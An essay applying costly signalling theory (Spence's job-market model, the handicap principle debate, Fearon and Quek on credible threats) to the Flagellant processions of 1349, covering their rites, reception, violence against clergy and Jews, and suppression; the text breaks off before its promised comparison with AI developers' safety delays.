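# Costly self-punishment as a signal: the Flagellants and the credibility of AI developers' safety sacrifices

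## What makes a costly display believable?

Costly signalling theory, developed mainly in economics and biology, explains when an observer can infer a hidden trait from a sacrifice. It bears on both the Flagellants, bands of penitents who whipped themselves in the public squares of northern Europe in 1349, and an AI developer that delays a finished product on safety grounds. Both seem to offer what they have given up as evidence of their sincerity. But an insincere penitent could also whip himself, and a company may have other reasons to delay a product.

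In signaling theory, a sender makes a display and a receiver decides what to infer from it. The sender has a type, which is a trait that the sender knows and the receiver wants to learn. In the simplest case there are two types, sincere and insincere. The difficulty is that an insincere sender also gains if the receiver thinks it is sincere.

Economists call a statement cheap talk when it costs the speaker the same, usually nothing, whether it is true or false. Cheap talk can inform when the speaker and listener want much the same thing. Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2025) point out in *Undermining Mental Proof* that when people have a reason to lie, bare assertions lose credibility, and listeners dismiss honest speakers along with the liars. Reputation, social norms and legal penalties can restore some of that credibility. Costly displays matter most where those supports are weak, or where the claim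 is hard to check, as a claim about one's own intentions usually is.

A display separates types of sender when only one type makes it. If every type makes it, the types pool, and the receiver learns nothing about which type the sender is.

### The separating condition

Whether a display separates depends on what each type pays and what each type stands to gain. Let B be the benefit a sender gets when the receiver believes the display, and let c be the extra cost of sending it rather than staying silent. A sender who weighs the two will send the display if B is larger than c. So the sincere send it, and the insincere hold back, when

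c(sincere) < B < c(insincere).

Suppose that being believed is worth 100 to a sender, and that the display costs a sincere sender 40 and an insincere one 130. The sincere sender gains 60 by making the display. The insincere sender would lose 30 and so doesn't make it, which means a receiver who sees the display can be sure the sender is sincere. If the value of being believed rises to 200, perhaps because the public has come to admire such displays, the insincere sender gains 70 and makes the display too. It then no longer separates the two types, even though its cost to each hasn't changed. A sacrifice that was good evidence of sincerity when hardly anyone rewarded it can therefore become poor evidence once it is known to bring fame or money.

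The logic comes from Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), which models how an employer who cannot observe an applicant's ability might infer it from schooling. Some applicants will produce 1 unit of value and others 2, and schooling adds nothing to either figure. A quantity y of schooling costs the weaker applicants y and the abler ones y/2. The employer pays a wage of 2 to anyone whose schooling reaches some level y*, and a wage of 1 to everyone else. A weak applicant skips school if 1 > 2 − y*, or y* > 1. An able applicant attends if 2 − y*/2 > 1, or y* < 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the applicants perfectly. This is the inequality above with B equal to 1, the gap between the two wages.

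Spence counts time and psychological strain as signalling costs along with money, so physical pain fits the model too. The sender doesn't have to think of the act as a signal. A student may go to college out of love for the subject, and employers still learn something about the student from it.

In this model, a schooling requirement of 1.9 sorts applicants no better than a requirement of 1.1, and only makes the able get more schooling. If half the applicants are able, everyone would earn the average, 1.5, without signalling. That is more than an able applicant keeps after paying for any amount of schooling that would separate the two groups. Similarly, once a display is severe enough to make the insincere drop out, more suffering adds no information about who is sincere.

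A costly requirement can also persist even if the employer learns nothing from it. Suppose the employer assumes the worst of anyone without the certificate and treats certificate holders as average. If half the applicants are able and the requirement is below half a unit, both groups will find it worth meeting, and everyone will hold the certificate. A difference in costs between the groups doesn't guarantee separation either. If schooling comes only in lumps of one unit or three, one unit is too little to keep the less able out and three are too much for the able to find worthwhile, so Spence calls the difference in costs necessary but not sufficient.

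Spence's job market has two features that some other settings lack. First, the employer eventually sees how well the new staff work and can correct a mistaken belief about schooling. Where a receiver never learns the sender's true type, a mistaken belief about a display can last for a very long time. Second, job seekers enter the market too seldom to build a reputation for honesty, so Spence leaves reputation out. A sender that faces the same public year after year has its reputation as a further reason to tell the truth.

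### Which trait the cost follows

A difference in cost helps only if it varies with the trait the receiver cares about. Barker, Power and colleagues (2019) give the example of a $100 gift to charity in *Content, Cost and Context*, a framework for studying human signals. The gift is a large cost for a poor donor and a trivial one for a rich philanthropist. It is therefore decent evidence of wealth but much weaker evidence of generosity, though onlookers may well read it as generosity because a lavish gift can suggest either. Spence had noticed the same thing about schooling, whose cost may vary with one kind of ability but not another.

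Barker and colleagues distinguish signals of a sender's capital (such as wealth, strength, skill or social ties) from signals of its character, meaning its values and commitments. Character, which includes sincerity, is harder to signal because it concerns the sender's future behavior, which only time can confirm. If a rich but insincere sender can bear a given loss more easily than a poor and sincere one, the inequality reverses, and the insincere sender may be the one who makes the display.

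The types can also differ in what they gain from being believed. Wojtowicz and DeDeo describe this possibility alongside Spence's, with a display that costs both types the same but benefits only one of them enough to justify sending it. Suppose the display costs everyone 100, and being believed is worth 140 to the sincere and 60 to the insincere. Only the sincere send it. An elaborate apology can work this way, because someone who hopes to keep a friendship for decades gains more from forgiveness than someone who is about to leave town. The general condition is that the benefit of sending the display exceeds the cost for the sincere but not for the insincere, whether the types differ in their costs, their benefits or both.

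A display can therefore lose its force when faking becomes easier, even if honest senders behave exactly as before. Wojtowicz and DeDeo raise this concern about generative AI, which lets anyone produce a letter that seems thoughtful without putting thought into it. If a new tool lowers the insincere sender's cost from 130 to 40, it matches the honest sender's cost, and the display no longer separates the two. If the tool halves both costs, to 20 and 65, the display still separates them, but only when the prize lies between 20 and 65. At a prize of 100, everyone sends it. Wojtowicz and DeDeo cite experiments by Glikson and Asscher (2023) in which people judged an apology less sincere, and were less willing to forgive, when its writer had relied heavily on AI. Light use, such as correcting the spelling, had neither effect. People seem to discount an apology roughly in line with the effort they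 think AI saved the writer.

### What the receiver learns

Few real displays sort senders perfectly. Some sincere senders stay silent and some insincere ones pay up, so the receiver needs a way to reason from rates, and Bayes' rule supplies it:

P(sincere, given display) = P(sincere) × P(display, if sincere) ÷ P(display).

Here P(display) is the share of all senders, sincere or insincere, who make the display. For example, if a receiver initially expects 30 of 100 senders to be sincere, and 90% of the sincere and 10% of the insincere make the display, then 27 sincere and 7 insincere senders make it. Since 27 of those 34 are sincere, the receiver's belief that a sender who makes the display is sincere rises from 30% to about 79%.

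Suppose instead that 70% of insincere senders make the display and nothing else changes. The display then comes from 27 sincere senders and 49 insincere ones, so the receiver's belief that a sender is sincere rises only to 27 out of 76, or about 36%. The receiver has learned almost nothing from the same costly act. If both types made the display at the same rate, belief would stay at 30%.

Silence is informative too. In the case with few impostors, only 3 of the 66 silent senders are sincere, so a receiver should give a silent sender about a 5% chance of being sincere. With many impostors, the figure is 3 out of 24, or about 13%. A custom of costly displays therefore damages the standing of sincere people who decline to take part, especially when the display is most informative.

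The amount of suffering affects this calculation only by changing how often sincere and insincere people make the display. A spectator moved by a painful sight has vivid evidence about the sender but usually none about how many insincere people would have done the same. That number accounts for the difference between 79% and 36%.

Bayes' rule also shows where the earlier example, with its prize of 200, might settle. If everyone made the display, receivers' belief that a sender is sincere would stay at 30%, and those who noticed this would reward the display less. Suppose they reward it in proportion to their belief. An insincere sender then earns 200 times that belief, at a cost of 130, so more of them join until belief falls to 65%. If all 30 sincere senders make the display, that happens when about 16 of the 70 insincere ones have joined them. Game theorists call this a hybrid equilibrium,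 in which a type sends different signals with some probability. It probably describes most public displays better than either perfect separation or complete pooling.

### Is a signal honest because it is costly?

In a popular version of the theory, signals are honest because they are costly. This idea comes from the biologist Amotz Zahavi, who in 1975 proposed what became known as the handicap principle. He wanted to explain ornaments, such as the peacock's train, that seem to endanger the males that carry them. Zahavi thought the danger was the purpose of the ornament because it tests the male. A female who chooses a male that has survived with a heavy handicap can be confident of his quality. Zahavi later extended the idea to every kind of signal, arguing that signals are reliable because they are wasteful.

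Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, review how Zahavi's idea entered the textbooks and argue that it is wrong. Early mathematical models failed to support it. Richard Dawkins objected that, by the same reasoning, evolution ought to favour males with one leg and one eye. A costly ornament can spread if it brings enough matings to outweigh the harm, but then it spreads despite its cost. Penn and Számadó add that Zahavi's reasoning is circular because it explains costly signals by their reliability and their reliability by their cost.

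The biologist Alan Grafen revived the idea in 1990 with a model in which males differ in quality and choose how much to advertise. Each extra bit of advertising harms a low-quality male more than a high-quality one. Better males therefore advertise more, which makes the advertising an honest signal of quality. Grafen said the model vindicated Zahavi's main claims, and John Maynard Smith, a leading sceptic, publicly apologised to Zahavi.

 

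Penn and Számadó argue that Grafen's mathematics constrains only marginal costs, meaning how much a little more display costs one type of sender compared with the other, and not the total cost to an honest sender. On their reading, that total is positive because Grafen separately assumed that the worst males' signals cost nothing. Without that assumption, his model is close to Spence's, and Spence never held that waste makes people honest.

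Later models contradict the popular rule by showing that the costs honest senders bear are neither sufficient nor necessary for honesty. Spence's certificate that everybody buys shows why they are not sufficient. To show why they are not necessary, Penn and Számadó describe a model that the biologist Magnus Enquist published in 1985. Two animals want the same resource, and each can give a "strong" or a "weak" signal at no cost. A weak animal that poses as strong will scare off other weak ones, but it will sometimes have to fight an animal that really is strong. If the harm from being beaten outweighs the gain from bluffing, weak animals signal honestly and no animal bears a cost for its signal. Similarly, Barker and colleagues mention reporters who lose their jobs when their stories turn out to be unfounded, a penalty that honest reporters never face.

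Part of this dispute is about names. Penn and Számadó accept that calling Grafen's model the handicap hypothesis would do no harm if people did not then confuse two different ideas. The confusion matters because it affects how people judge a display. Someone who follows the popular rule will ask how much the sender suffered, while someone who follows Spence will ask what the same act would have cost a fraud, and these questions can lead to opposite conclusions about whether to believe the sender.

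In *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022) tested the two rules against each other with 196 students in Budapest. The computer assigned a sender high or low quality, and the sender chose one of two meaningless symbols. A receiver saw the symbol and decided whether to hand over a resource. All senders wanted the resource, but the receiver did well only by giving it to high-quality senders and refusing the rest. Success was worth 1,200 forints. Players changed partners and roles between rounds, played each version of the game for 20 rounds, and learned the sender's true quality after every decision.

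The nine versions of the game independently varied the price a high-quality sender paid for the stronger symbol and the surcharge for choosing that symbol over the weaker one. The price was 100 forints, nothing, or minus 100 (a small bonus). In three versions there was no surcharge, in three it was 1,500 forints for everybody, and in three it was 1,500 for low-quality senders and 200 for high-quality ones. Only the last three versions satisfy the separating condition, since 200 < 1,200 < 1,500.

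Honesty depended on the surcharge. Symbols matched the sender's quality 71% of the time when the surcharge depended on quality, 56% when it was the same for everyone, and 49%, about chance, when there was none. Receivers made the right decision in 58%, 52% and 48% of cases respectively. The price honest senders paid had no significant effect, with honesty at 60% when they paid, 57% when the symbol was free and 59% when they received a bonus.

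This is good evidence for Spence's rule, with some qualifications. The price varied by only 200 forints, while the surcharges went up to 1,500, so the price had less opportunity to show an effect. High-quality senders in the three successful versions also always gave something up by using the stronger symbol. Even when it earned them a bonus of 100, the weaker one would have earned them 300. The experiment therefore shows that honest senders can signal without losing money, but not that they can signal without giving anything up. High- and low-quality senders also did not separate completely. In the last rounds of the successful versions, about 65% of high-quality senders used the stronger symbol, though all of them could have profited from it, and over 90% of low-quality senders used the weaker one. The stronger symbol was still a useful signal. With the two types equally common, Bayes'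 rule implies that it should have raised a receiver's belief that the sender was high-quality from 50% to at least 87%.

### When the sender pays

The inequality does not include when the sender bears the cost, and for promises the timing is crucial. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways a government can show that it means a threat. It can sink costs, for example by mobilising troops, so that it has already borne a cost it cannot recover whatever it does next. Or it can tie its hands by making a promise that costs little to give but would be costly to break. In Fearon's case, voters at home impose that later cost by punishing a leader who backs down.

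Self-punishment, meaning harm that senders inflict on themselves without repairing anything for anyone else, is close to a pure sunk cost, like burning money. Such a cost has no built-in connection with sincerity. Burning a banknote costs everyone the same amount, so if it distinguishes sincere senders from insincere ones, it must be because the loss hurts them differently or because they expect different rewards.

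Tied hands do have such a connection, because the penalty falls on those who break their word. Imagine a promise with a penalty of 500 for default. A sincere sender expects to default only 5% of the time, if circumstances change badly, so the expected penalty is 25. An insincere sender expects to default 60% of the time, so the expected penalty is 300. With a prize of 100, only sincere senders gain by promising, and most of them never incur the penalty. But if the public would forget, or a court would be lenient, and the penalty is really 100, the expected penalties drop to 5 and 60. Both types will then promise, and the promise becomes close to cheap talk.

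In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff, whether they sink costs or tie their hands. They do better on average by tying their hands, even though this raises the risk of war, since a leader who has made it hard to back down may have to fight. Real actions rarely use only one method. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, observes that mobilisation does both, because the government must pay for the troops whatever happens and their presence improves its chances in a war. Unlike in Fearon's model, leaders can bluff when one action combines the two methods.

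In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) argues that Fearon's pair, sunk costs and tied hands, is incomplete. A sender may incur the cost at the time of the display or later, and the cost may or may not depend on whether the sender follows through. This gives four combinations, and Quek calls the other two instalment costs and reducible costs.

Instalment costs are fixed costs that fall due in the future. A person who signs a two-year lease to live near a new partner owes the rent every month, however the relationship goes. Quek's main example is a military base abroad, where construction is a sunk cost and upkeep is an instalment cost. Unlike with sunk costs, the sender may find a way to stop paying instalments, in which case the signal needs a further penalty to be credible.

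Reducible costs are costs the sender has already incurred but can offset by following through. Quek's everyday example is a person who threatens to move out after a quarrel and has already packed. The packing is wasted if the person stays but saves work if they go, so it makes the threat easier to carry out. A government that builds bomb shelters during a crisis does something similar.

Quek tested all four kinds on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Each participant read that Country X had threatened Country Z with war over territory, and that the threat carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from costless to extremely costly. A single sentence described the kind of cost. Participants then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

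| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | If the sender follows through | Rating at cost 0 | At cost 2 | At cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | At the time of the display | The cost stays lost | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | Later | Nothing falls due | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment | Later | The cost still falls due | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | At the time of the display | The sender recovers the cost | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

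For sunk costs, tied hands and instalments, a small cost persuaded people no better than no cost at all. Quek connects this with Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal may reveal how little the sender is willing to pay. A large cost raised the ratings for sunk costs and tied hands. For instalments, the difference between a large cost and none was not statistically significant, perhaps because people discount future payments. Only reducible costs, the fourth kind, gained credibility both from none to small and from small to large.

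Comparisons between kinds of signal need care because wording alone affected the ratings. The four costless threats were the same in substance, since X would never bear any cost, yet their ratings ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. That 1.34-point difference is larger than the effect of a large sunk cost (0.85). Ratings for reducible costs rose most steeply partly because they started lowest, and at the highest cost level they were almost the same as those for tied hands. The safer conclusion is that, within each kind, large costs tend to persuade and small ones mostly do not.

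These ratings also measure what people believe about a threat, which may differ from what the threat is evidence for. Quek had found such a gap in earlier experiments, in which participants played a signalling game against each other. Senders assigned a strong resolve were more likely to sink costs, so sinking costs was informative, but receivers gave way just as often when senders didn't do it.

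## What did the Flagellants do, and how were they received?

The Flagellants, most of them laymen, marched through Germany and the Low Countries in 1348 and 1349, hoping their penance would persuade God to hold back the plague. Applying the separating condition to them requires knowing what they endured and gave up by taking part, what they gained, and what else they did while the crowds admired them. Almost every European chronicler described the movement, but most were clerics, and the Flagellants had quarrelled with the clergy. Norman Cohn's *The Pursuit of the Millennium* (1970), an influential modern account, draws mostly on these writers, and Cohn admits that it was not always easy to tell how far they distorted what they described.

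### From Perugia to the Rhine

Whipping was already an old penance by 1260. Gobel (2017) notes in *Liturgical Processions in the Black Death* that Augustine and Benedict prescribed it in the fifth and sixth centuries. Italian hermits began to whip themselves voluntarily in the eleventh century, and in 1260 masses of laymen first did so in the street.

A hermit of Perugia, in central Italy, started the first Flagellant processions in 1260. Italy had suffered famine in 1258 and plague in 1259, and supporters of the pope were at war with those of the emperor. Prophecies circulating under the name of Joachim of Fiore, a Calabrian abbot, had also led many Italians to expect a new age of the Holy Spirit that year. Men and boys marched from town to town behind banners and candles, usually led by priests, and flogged themselves for hours in front of the churches. The practice quickly spread south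 to Rome and north to the cities of Lombardy. At Reggio the chief magistrate, the bishop and all the guilds joined in.

According to Cohn, criminals confessed, robbers returned what they had stolen, moneylenders repaid interest and enemies made peace. Christian History Institute's *It Happened on October 20* quotes an account in which towns also opened their jails and let exiles come home. Some of this was reparation, which, unlike self-whipping alone, compensated victims at the wrongdoer's expense.

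The movement soon died down in Italy, though it led to many lasting brotherhoods, as Henderson (1978) describes in *The flagellant movement and flagellant confraternities in central Italy, 1260-1400*. In 1261 and 1262 it crossed the Alps into southern Germany and the Rhineland, where the penitents had a uniform, their own hymns and a letter said to come from heaven. They turned against the clergy, and some claimed that merely taking part in a procession absolved a man of all his sins. The bishops excommunicated them, with help from princes such as the Duke of Bavaria.

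Uniformed, hymn-singing flagellants appeared again on the Rhine during a famine in 1296. Cohn infers that an underground movement connected 1262 with 1349, because the penitents of 1349 had similar rituals and read out almost the same letter. But Lerner (1981), in *The Black Death and Western European Eschatological Mentalities*, points out that people put forward versions of the letter repeatedly throughout the Middle Ages. This makes the letter weaker evidence, since somebody in 1349 could have found a copy without belonging to an underground movement.

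### The march of 1349

The Black Death was raging in the ports of Italy and southern France by early 1348. Cohn estimates that it killed about a third of the population of western Europe. Rosemary Horrox, whose *The Black Death* collects translated sources from the period, says the figure for England was probably 47% or 48%. In October 1348 the medical faculty of Paris attributed the epidemic to a conjunction of three planets in Aquarius three years earlier. The more common explanation was that God was punishing people for their sins.

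On that view, penance might avert the plague and should be done before it arrived. The processions usually came before the plague and had mostly moved on by the time people began to die, so the crowds generally had to judge the penitents before they could see whether the penance had worked.

The movement seems to have started in Hungary late in 1348. It reached Bohemia by March 1349, Magdeburg and Lübeck by April, Würzburg and Augsburg by May, Strasbourg and Constance by June, and Flanders by July. In each region, the excitement stayed high for about three months and then subsided.

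Most of the usable figures come from Cohn. Bands ranged from 50 men to 500 or more. A new band reached Strasbourg every week for half a year, and about 1,000 townsmen reportedly joined and marched off, some up the Rhine and some down it. At Tournai, in the Low Countries, 5,300 Flagellants arrived in two and a half months. A monastery in the same region had to feed 2,500 of them in half a year. Cohn regards the numbers for Tournai and the monastery as reliable, but suspects some exaggeration in a report that 3,000 camped outside Erfurt when the town shut its gates.

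### The rite and its rules

Henry of Herford, a German Dominican friar, left one of the fullest descriptions, which Horrox translates. The whip was a stick with three knotted thongs. Two needle-sharp pieces of metal ran through each knot and formed a cross, whose points stuck out by up to the length of a grain of wheat. Henry saw these points go so deep into the flesh that it took more than two attempts to pull them out.

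On reaching a town, the men pulled their hoods down over their foreheads and walked to the church, singing. They shut themselves in, stripped, and covered themselves from the navel down with a pleated linen cloth. Then they came out through the north door, if the church had one. The north side was considered unlucky, and parishes often buried suicides there. Horrox takes the choice as a statement of the men's unworthiness. One by one they lay down beside the path in positions that represented their sins. One man then went down the line, striking each man with a whip, praying that God would forgive him and telling him to rise.

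After that they walked in pairs, singing. Whenever the hymn came to the Passion of Christ, they dropped "like logs" onto their faces, arms outstretched, whether they landed on clean ground, thorns, nettles or stones. They usually sang the hymn three times. Henry thought the Flagellants were fools, but he wrote that "a man would need a heart of stone to watch this without tears."

Cohn pieces together a slightly different ceremony from many sources. The penitents form a circle in front of the church, and the Master, a layman who commands the band, pronounces the absolution. If a woman or a priest enters the circle, the rite becomes invalid and the men have to start again. Henry, by contrast, calls the Flagellants a race "without a head", a phrase from a prophecy of the time, and suggests that they had either no leader or no brains. Since Cohn found much the same organisation almost everywhere,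 Henry was probably wrong about the leaders.

Recruits had to accept more than the whipping. Each joined for 33 days, one for each year people believed Christ had spent on earth, though some accounts say 34. The nineteenth-century medical historian Hecker writes in *The Black Death in the Fourteenth Century* that, to join, a recruit had to declare that he was reconciled with everyone, have his wife's consent if married, and carry fourpence for each day so as not to be a burden. He confessed his sins to the Master and swore to obey him absolutely until the march was over.

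For those weeks he could not bathe, shave, change his clothes or sleep in a soft bed. If someone took him in, he could wash his hands only while kneeling on the floor. He needed the Master's permission to speak to the other men. He had to keep away from women, including his wife, and if he said one word to a woman he had to kneel while the Master beat him. He whipped himself twice a day in public and a third time at night in the bedroom, which came to 99 times over the full term. Most of these hardships were sunk costs, since nothing he did later could undo them.

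### The letter from heaven

The Flagellants had no commission from any bishop. They based their authority on a letter they said was from God, which they read aloud to the crowd as the climax of the performance.

In the German text of the 1260s, a marble tablet shining with supernatural light comes down onto the altar of the Church of the Holy Sepulchre in Jerusalem, and an angel reads out God's message on it. God is angry about pride, blasphemy, adultery, usury and the neglect of the Sabbath and the Friday fast. He has already sent earthquakes, famine, disease and Saracen armies. None of these has worked, so he has decided to kill every living thing. The Virgin and the angels beg him to give mankind one last chance, and he agrees, promising good harvests if people reform. When the faithful in Jerusalem look for a way to cure people of sin, the angel returns and tells them to go on a 33-day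 flagellant procession. Any priest who fails to pass the message on to his congregation will be damned.

In 1349 someone added a paragraph about the plague to the letter. The letter helped the Flagellants by explaining why they whipped themselves and why they did so for 33 days. It also made things difficult for doubting priests, whose silence about it became evidence of their worldliness. Cohn writes that nobody in the crowds questioned whether it was genuine.

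### How the towns received them

Towns rang their bells when a procession approached. Onlookers sobbed and groaned through the rite and the reading, then hurried to invite the penitents into their homes. They helped pay for the candles and flags, and town authorities spent public money freely on the visitors. Henry confirms that the Flagellants asked for neither food nor lodging but gratefully accepted people's many offerings.

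Some spectators dipped cloths in the Flagellants' blood, kept them as relics and pressed them to their eyes. Others brought sick relatives for healing. Once, people carried a dead child round the circle during the scourging, hoping he would come back to life.

The clergy had also been holding processions against the plague, but with much less success. Gobel argues that these had lost their effect because people were so used to them. Many churches had held a procession every Sunday since the twelfth century, and the clergy sang in Latin, which most listeners could not follow. The Flagellants kept the crosses, candles and hymns, but they sang in the local language and let laymen take an active part in their own salvation. Gobel also thinks that people lost faith in priests because the priests were dying of the plague. By some accounts, it killed at least 40% of the parish clergy. This loss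 of faith can't explain much about the many towns that welcomed the Flagellants before the plague arrived, unless news of priests dying elsewhere had the same effect.

Cohn puts more weight on the clergy's bad reputation. Even clerics complained that their colleagues bought and sold church offices, or played dice for them. Lay people wanted holy men whose self-denial seemed to guarantee that they could work miracles. They had trouble finding any among their priests, but the Flagellants looked like such men.

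The Flagellants weren't welcome everywhere. The people of Osnabrück never let them in, although, as Henry notes, their wives and other women clamoured for them. In London the same suffering apparently won nobody over. The chronicler Robert of Avesbury, in Horrox's translation, counts more than 120 men (600 in some modern retellings), mostly from Holland and Zeeland, who arrived around 29 September 1349. Twice a day they walked barefoot in procession, sometimes in St Paul's, wearing hoods with red crosses and lashing their bleeding bodies with spiked whips. Three times in each procession they lay down, and each man in turn stepped over the others and struck them.

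Avesbury describes all this without praise or blame, and Cohn finds no English followers. Another English chronicler, Thomas Walsingham, reports a complaint that the penitents were acting without the pope's permission. Nobody recorded why Londoners did not join. The visitors sang in their own language, which few in the crowd would have understood, and the plague had already been through the city, so there was less of it left to avert.

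### The quarrel with the clergy

As their fame grew, the Flagellants made greater claims. They said the whippings absolved them of all sin and assured them of heaven, and that they could drive out devils, heal the sick and raise the dead. Some said they ate and drank with Christ, and others that their blood mingled with his and had the same power to redeem. The Masters were already hearing confessions and granting absolution, which the Church held only a priest could do.

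Henry writes that clerics then asked how the Flagellants could preach when nobody had sent them. The Flagellants asked in return who had sent the clerics, and how a priest knew that he was really consecrating the body of Christ. They said their own instructions came directly from God.

Henry's answer comes from Pope Innocent III, who had written about heretics more than a century earlier. Innocent reasoned that because an inward calling is invisible, a preacher who claims one has to prove it, either by working a miracle, as Moses did when he turned his staff into a snake, or by pointing to scripture. In signalling terms, Innocent treated a claimed calling as cheap talk and asked for a signal that would separate true preachers from false ones. He did not list suffering as a proof, though the crowds who treasured the bloody cloths evidently thought it should count.

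The quarrel also turned violent. Henry writes that Flagellants near Meissen, furious at two Dominicans who had tried to reason with them, stoned one to death while the other ran, and that Flagellants did similar things in many other places. Cohn adds that German Flagellants interrupted church services, refused to show reverence to the consecrated bread and declared that priests who contradicted them should burn. The pope complained that they seized church property. A French chronicler wrote that they meant to destroy the Church and kill all the clergy. Cohn sees no reason to think either man exaggerated, but both had taken sides in the dispute, as had Henry, who was a Dominican like the man killed at Meissen.

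### How radical was the movement?

Cohn explains the violence by millenarianism, the belief that God is about to transform life on earth into something perfect. In his account, the penitents saw themselves as an army of saints, and in most places the movement ended as "a militant and bloodthirsty pursuit of the Millennium". As evidence, he cites a chronicler who reported that the processions were to continue for 33 years, until Christendom was saved. Kieckhefer (1974) re-examined the case in *Radical tendencies in the flagellant movement of the mid-fourteenth century*. Lerner, who sets out part of Kieckhefer's argument and largely accepts it, concedes that the evidence for millenarian Flagellants in 1349 is very slender, consisting by his count of two inconclusive texts.

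Cohn calls the heavenly letter the manifesto of the Flagellant movement. The Strasbourg chronicler Fritsche Closener records the version that Flagellants read out in the city during a sermon. In it Christ promises a time of blessing and fruitfulness if people mend their ways. Lerner objects that the promise is vague, that the passage was circulating by about 1200 at the latest, and that the letter's overall message is simply to repent and be saved.

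The other is a song that an anonymous theologian attributed to the Flagellants. It prophesied that the religious orders would die out within seventeen years of 1349 and that a new order would replace them. Cohn is certain that the Flagellants meant themselves by the new order. But that isn't stated in the text, which also predicts that the old orders will return "with great glory" before the world ends, an odd prediction for enemies of the Church to make. The theologian was also writing in the fifteenth century, and Kieckhefer suspects that he confused the marchers of 1349 with the secret flagellant sects that came later.

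Lerner still thinks the Flagellants were probably millenarians, but only in the way that most people who thought about the plague's meaning were. In his account, they marched to appease God and ward off the disease. That motive fits what the men did during their 33 days better than a plan for revolution does. It doesn't explain away the stoning at Meissen, but it makes it harder to treat the stoning as the movement's real purpose.

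### The killing of Jews

The massacres of Jews during the Black Death began before the Flagellants set out. Christians accused Jews of poisoning the wells, tortured some of them into confessing, and burned whole communities. On 26 September 1348 Pope Clement VI issued a bull forbidding Christians to injure or kill Jews on their own authority and directing anyone with a complaint to a competent court. Jew in the Pew's *Pope Clement VI Exonerates Jews from Causing the Black Death* (2015) includes part of the bull.

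It did not stop the killing. In Heinrich Truchessis's fourteenth-century narrative of Germany in 1348–49, the Jews of Esslingen burn themselves in their houses and synagogue in the last days of December 1348. At Zofingen the town's consuls claimed to have found poison in a Jewish man's barrel, and three Jews died on the wheel. At Strasbourg, opponents overthrew the authorities who had tried to save the Jews, and the city burned its Jewish community in February 1349, four months before the Flagellants came. Fordham University reproduces the account of Jacob von Königshofen, who took much of his material from Closener, probably an eyewitness.

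Cohn accepts that the Flagellants had no part in this first wave, which he thinks was over by March 1349. He holds them responsible for a second wave that began in July. When Flagellants entered Frankfurt that month, they rushed to the Jewish quarter, where townspeople joined them in killing everyone. In August the spectators at a scourging in Mainz turned on the Jews and wiped out the largest Jewish community in Germany. At Cologne a band camped outside the walls came in, gathered a crowd and attacked the Jews against the council's wishes. At Brussels the Flagellants' approach, together with the rumour about the wells, set off the murder of some 600 people whom the Duke of Brabant had tried to protect. Clement later made such killings one of his chief charges against the movement, accusing most of the Flagellants or their followers of "shedding the blood of Jews, whom Christian piety accepts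 and sustains".

The Flagellants led the killing at Frankfurt, but at Mainz their audience turned violent, and at Brussels the killing began before they arrived. Cohn concedes that the sources are too thin to say how many massacres the Flagellants led or instigated, though he believes there were many.

*The Black Death as a cause of the massacres of Jews* (1998) instead attributes the massacres to careful planning by Christian town governments, and denies that mobs maddened by plague carried them out. This explanation fits poorly with Cologne and Brussels, where those in power opposed the killing, but it weakens any general picture in which wandering penitents stirred up otherwise peaceful towns. *The Black Death and the Burning of Jews* (2011) is more cautious, and says that who ordered and led the massacres is still a matter of hypothesis.

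The Flagellants probably joined or set off massacres in several towns in the summer of 1349. At Frankfurt, at least, they were among the killers. The massacres were part of a persecution that other people had begun and would have continued without them. Cohn gives the Flagellants a larger role.

### The bull and the collapse

When the plague reached southern France in the spring of 1348, Clement VI himself instituted public flagellations, and large numbers of men and women took part. He later saw the danger in them, and when a band of Flagellants from Basel came to Avignon, where he held his court, he rebuked them.

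Princes and bishops in the affected areas meanwhile asked the University of Paris for advice. The university referred the matter to Pope Clement and sent him Jean du Fayt, a Flemish monk who had studied the movement in his homeland. Clement acted soon after hearing du Fayt's report. The Christian Post's *This week in Christian history* dates his bull against the Flagellants to 20 October 1349. Clement listed their errors of doctrine and their crimes against clergy and Jews in the bull, and warned that they might soon be too strong to stop if nobody opposed them now. He ordered the clergy to suppress the sect and arrest its leaders, and to burn them if necessary.

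Clement regarded most Flagellants as simple people whom heretics had knowingly led astray. In signalling terms, he thought that sincere and insincere men were making the same display.

The bull went to archbishops in Germany, Poland, France, England and Sweden. British History Online's *Regesta 143* records that on 3 December Clement also wrote to Edward III of England about this "superstitious and vain society", enclosing a copy of the bull and asking him to drive out any members who entered his realm. The Flagellants had visited London two months earlier. In France, Philip VI forbade public self-flagellation on pain of death, which kept the movement from spreading beyond Picardy.

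Cohn describes the bull's effect as immediate. Bishops banned the processions and excommunicated priests who had joined them. A count had Flagellants beheaded, authorities in Westphalia hanged many more, and towns around Trier executed nearly all they could find. Some Flagellants tore off their uniforms and ran. In Henry's account, however, the Flagellants ignored both the bishops and the pope until princes, nobles and powerful citizens began to keep them at a distance.

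The dates also suggest that Clement was finishing off a movement already in decline. It was over in the east by mid-1349 and began to fade in central and southern Germany soon afterwards, before Clement issued his bull. It lasted into late autumn only in the Low Countries and northern France. By then the recruits included more vagabonds and criminals, and the nobles and rich townsmen of the early months had dropped out.

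A few bands persisted. Tournai had to keep renewing its ban until 1351, and the Archbishop of Cologne was still dealing with Flagellants in 1357. Many others had reconciled with the Church earlier. They went to Rome to do penance in the Holy Year of 1350, and clerics beat them in front of the high altar of St Peter's.

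## What did the Flagellants' suffering prove, and what did it leave unproved?

A spectator in 1349 might have concluded from the whipping that the penitent was sincere, that he would behave well afterwards, that he had the authority to absolve and heal, and that the rite would keep the plague away. Crowds tended to accept all four conclusions together. But by Bayes' rule, the whipping supports a conclusion only if a man is more likely to whip himself when that conclusion is true than when it is false. By that test, it is fair evidence of sincerity, weak evidence about later conduct, and no evidence of special powers or protection from plague.

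### Was the penitent sincere?

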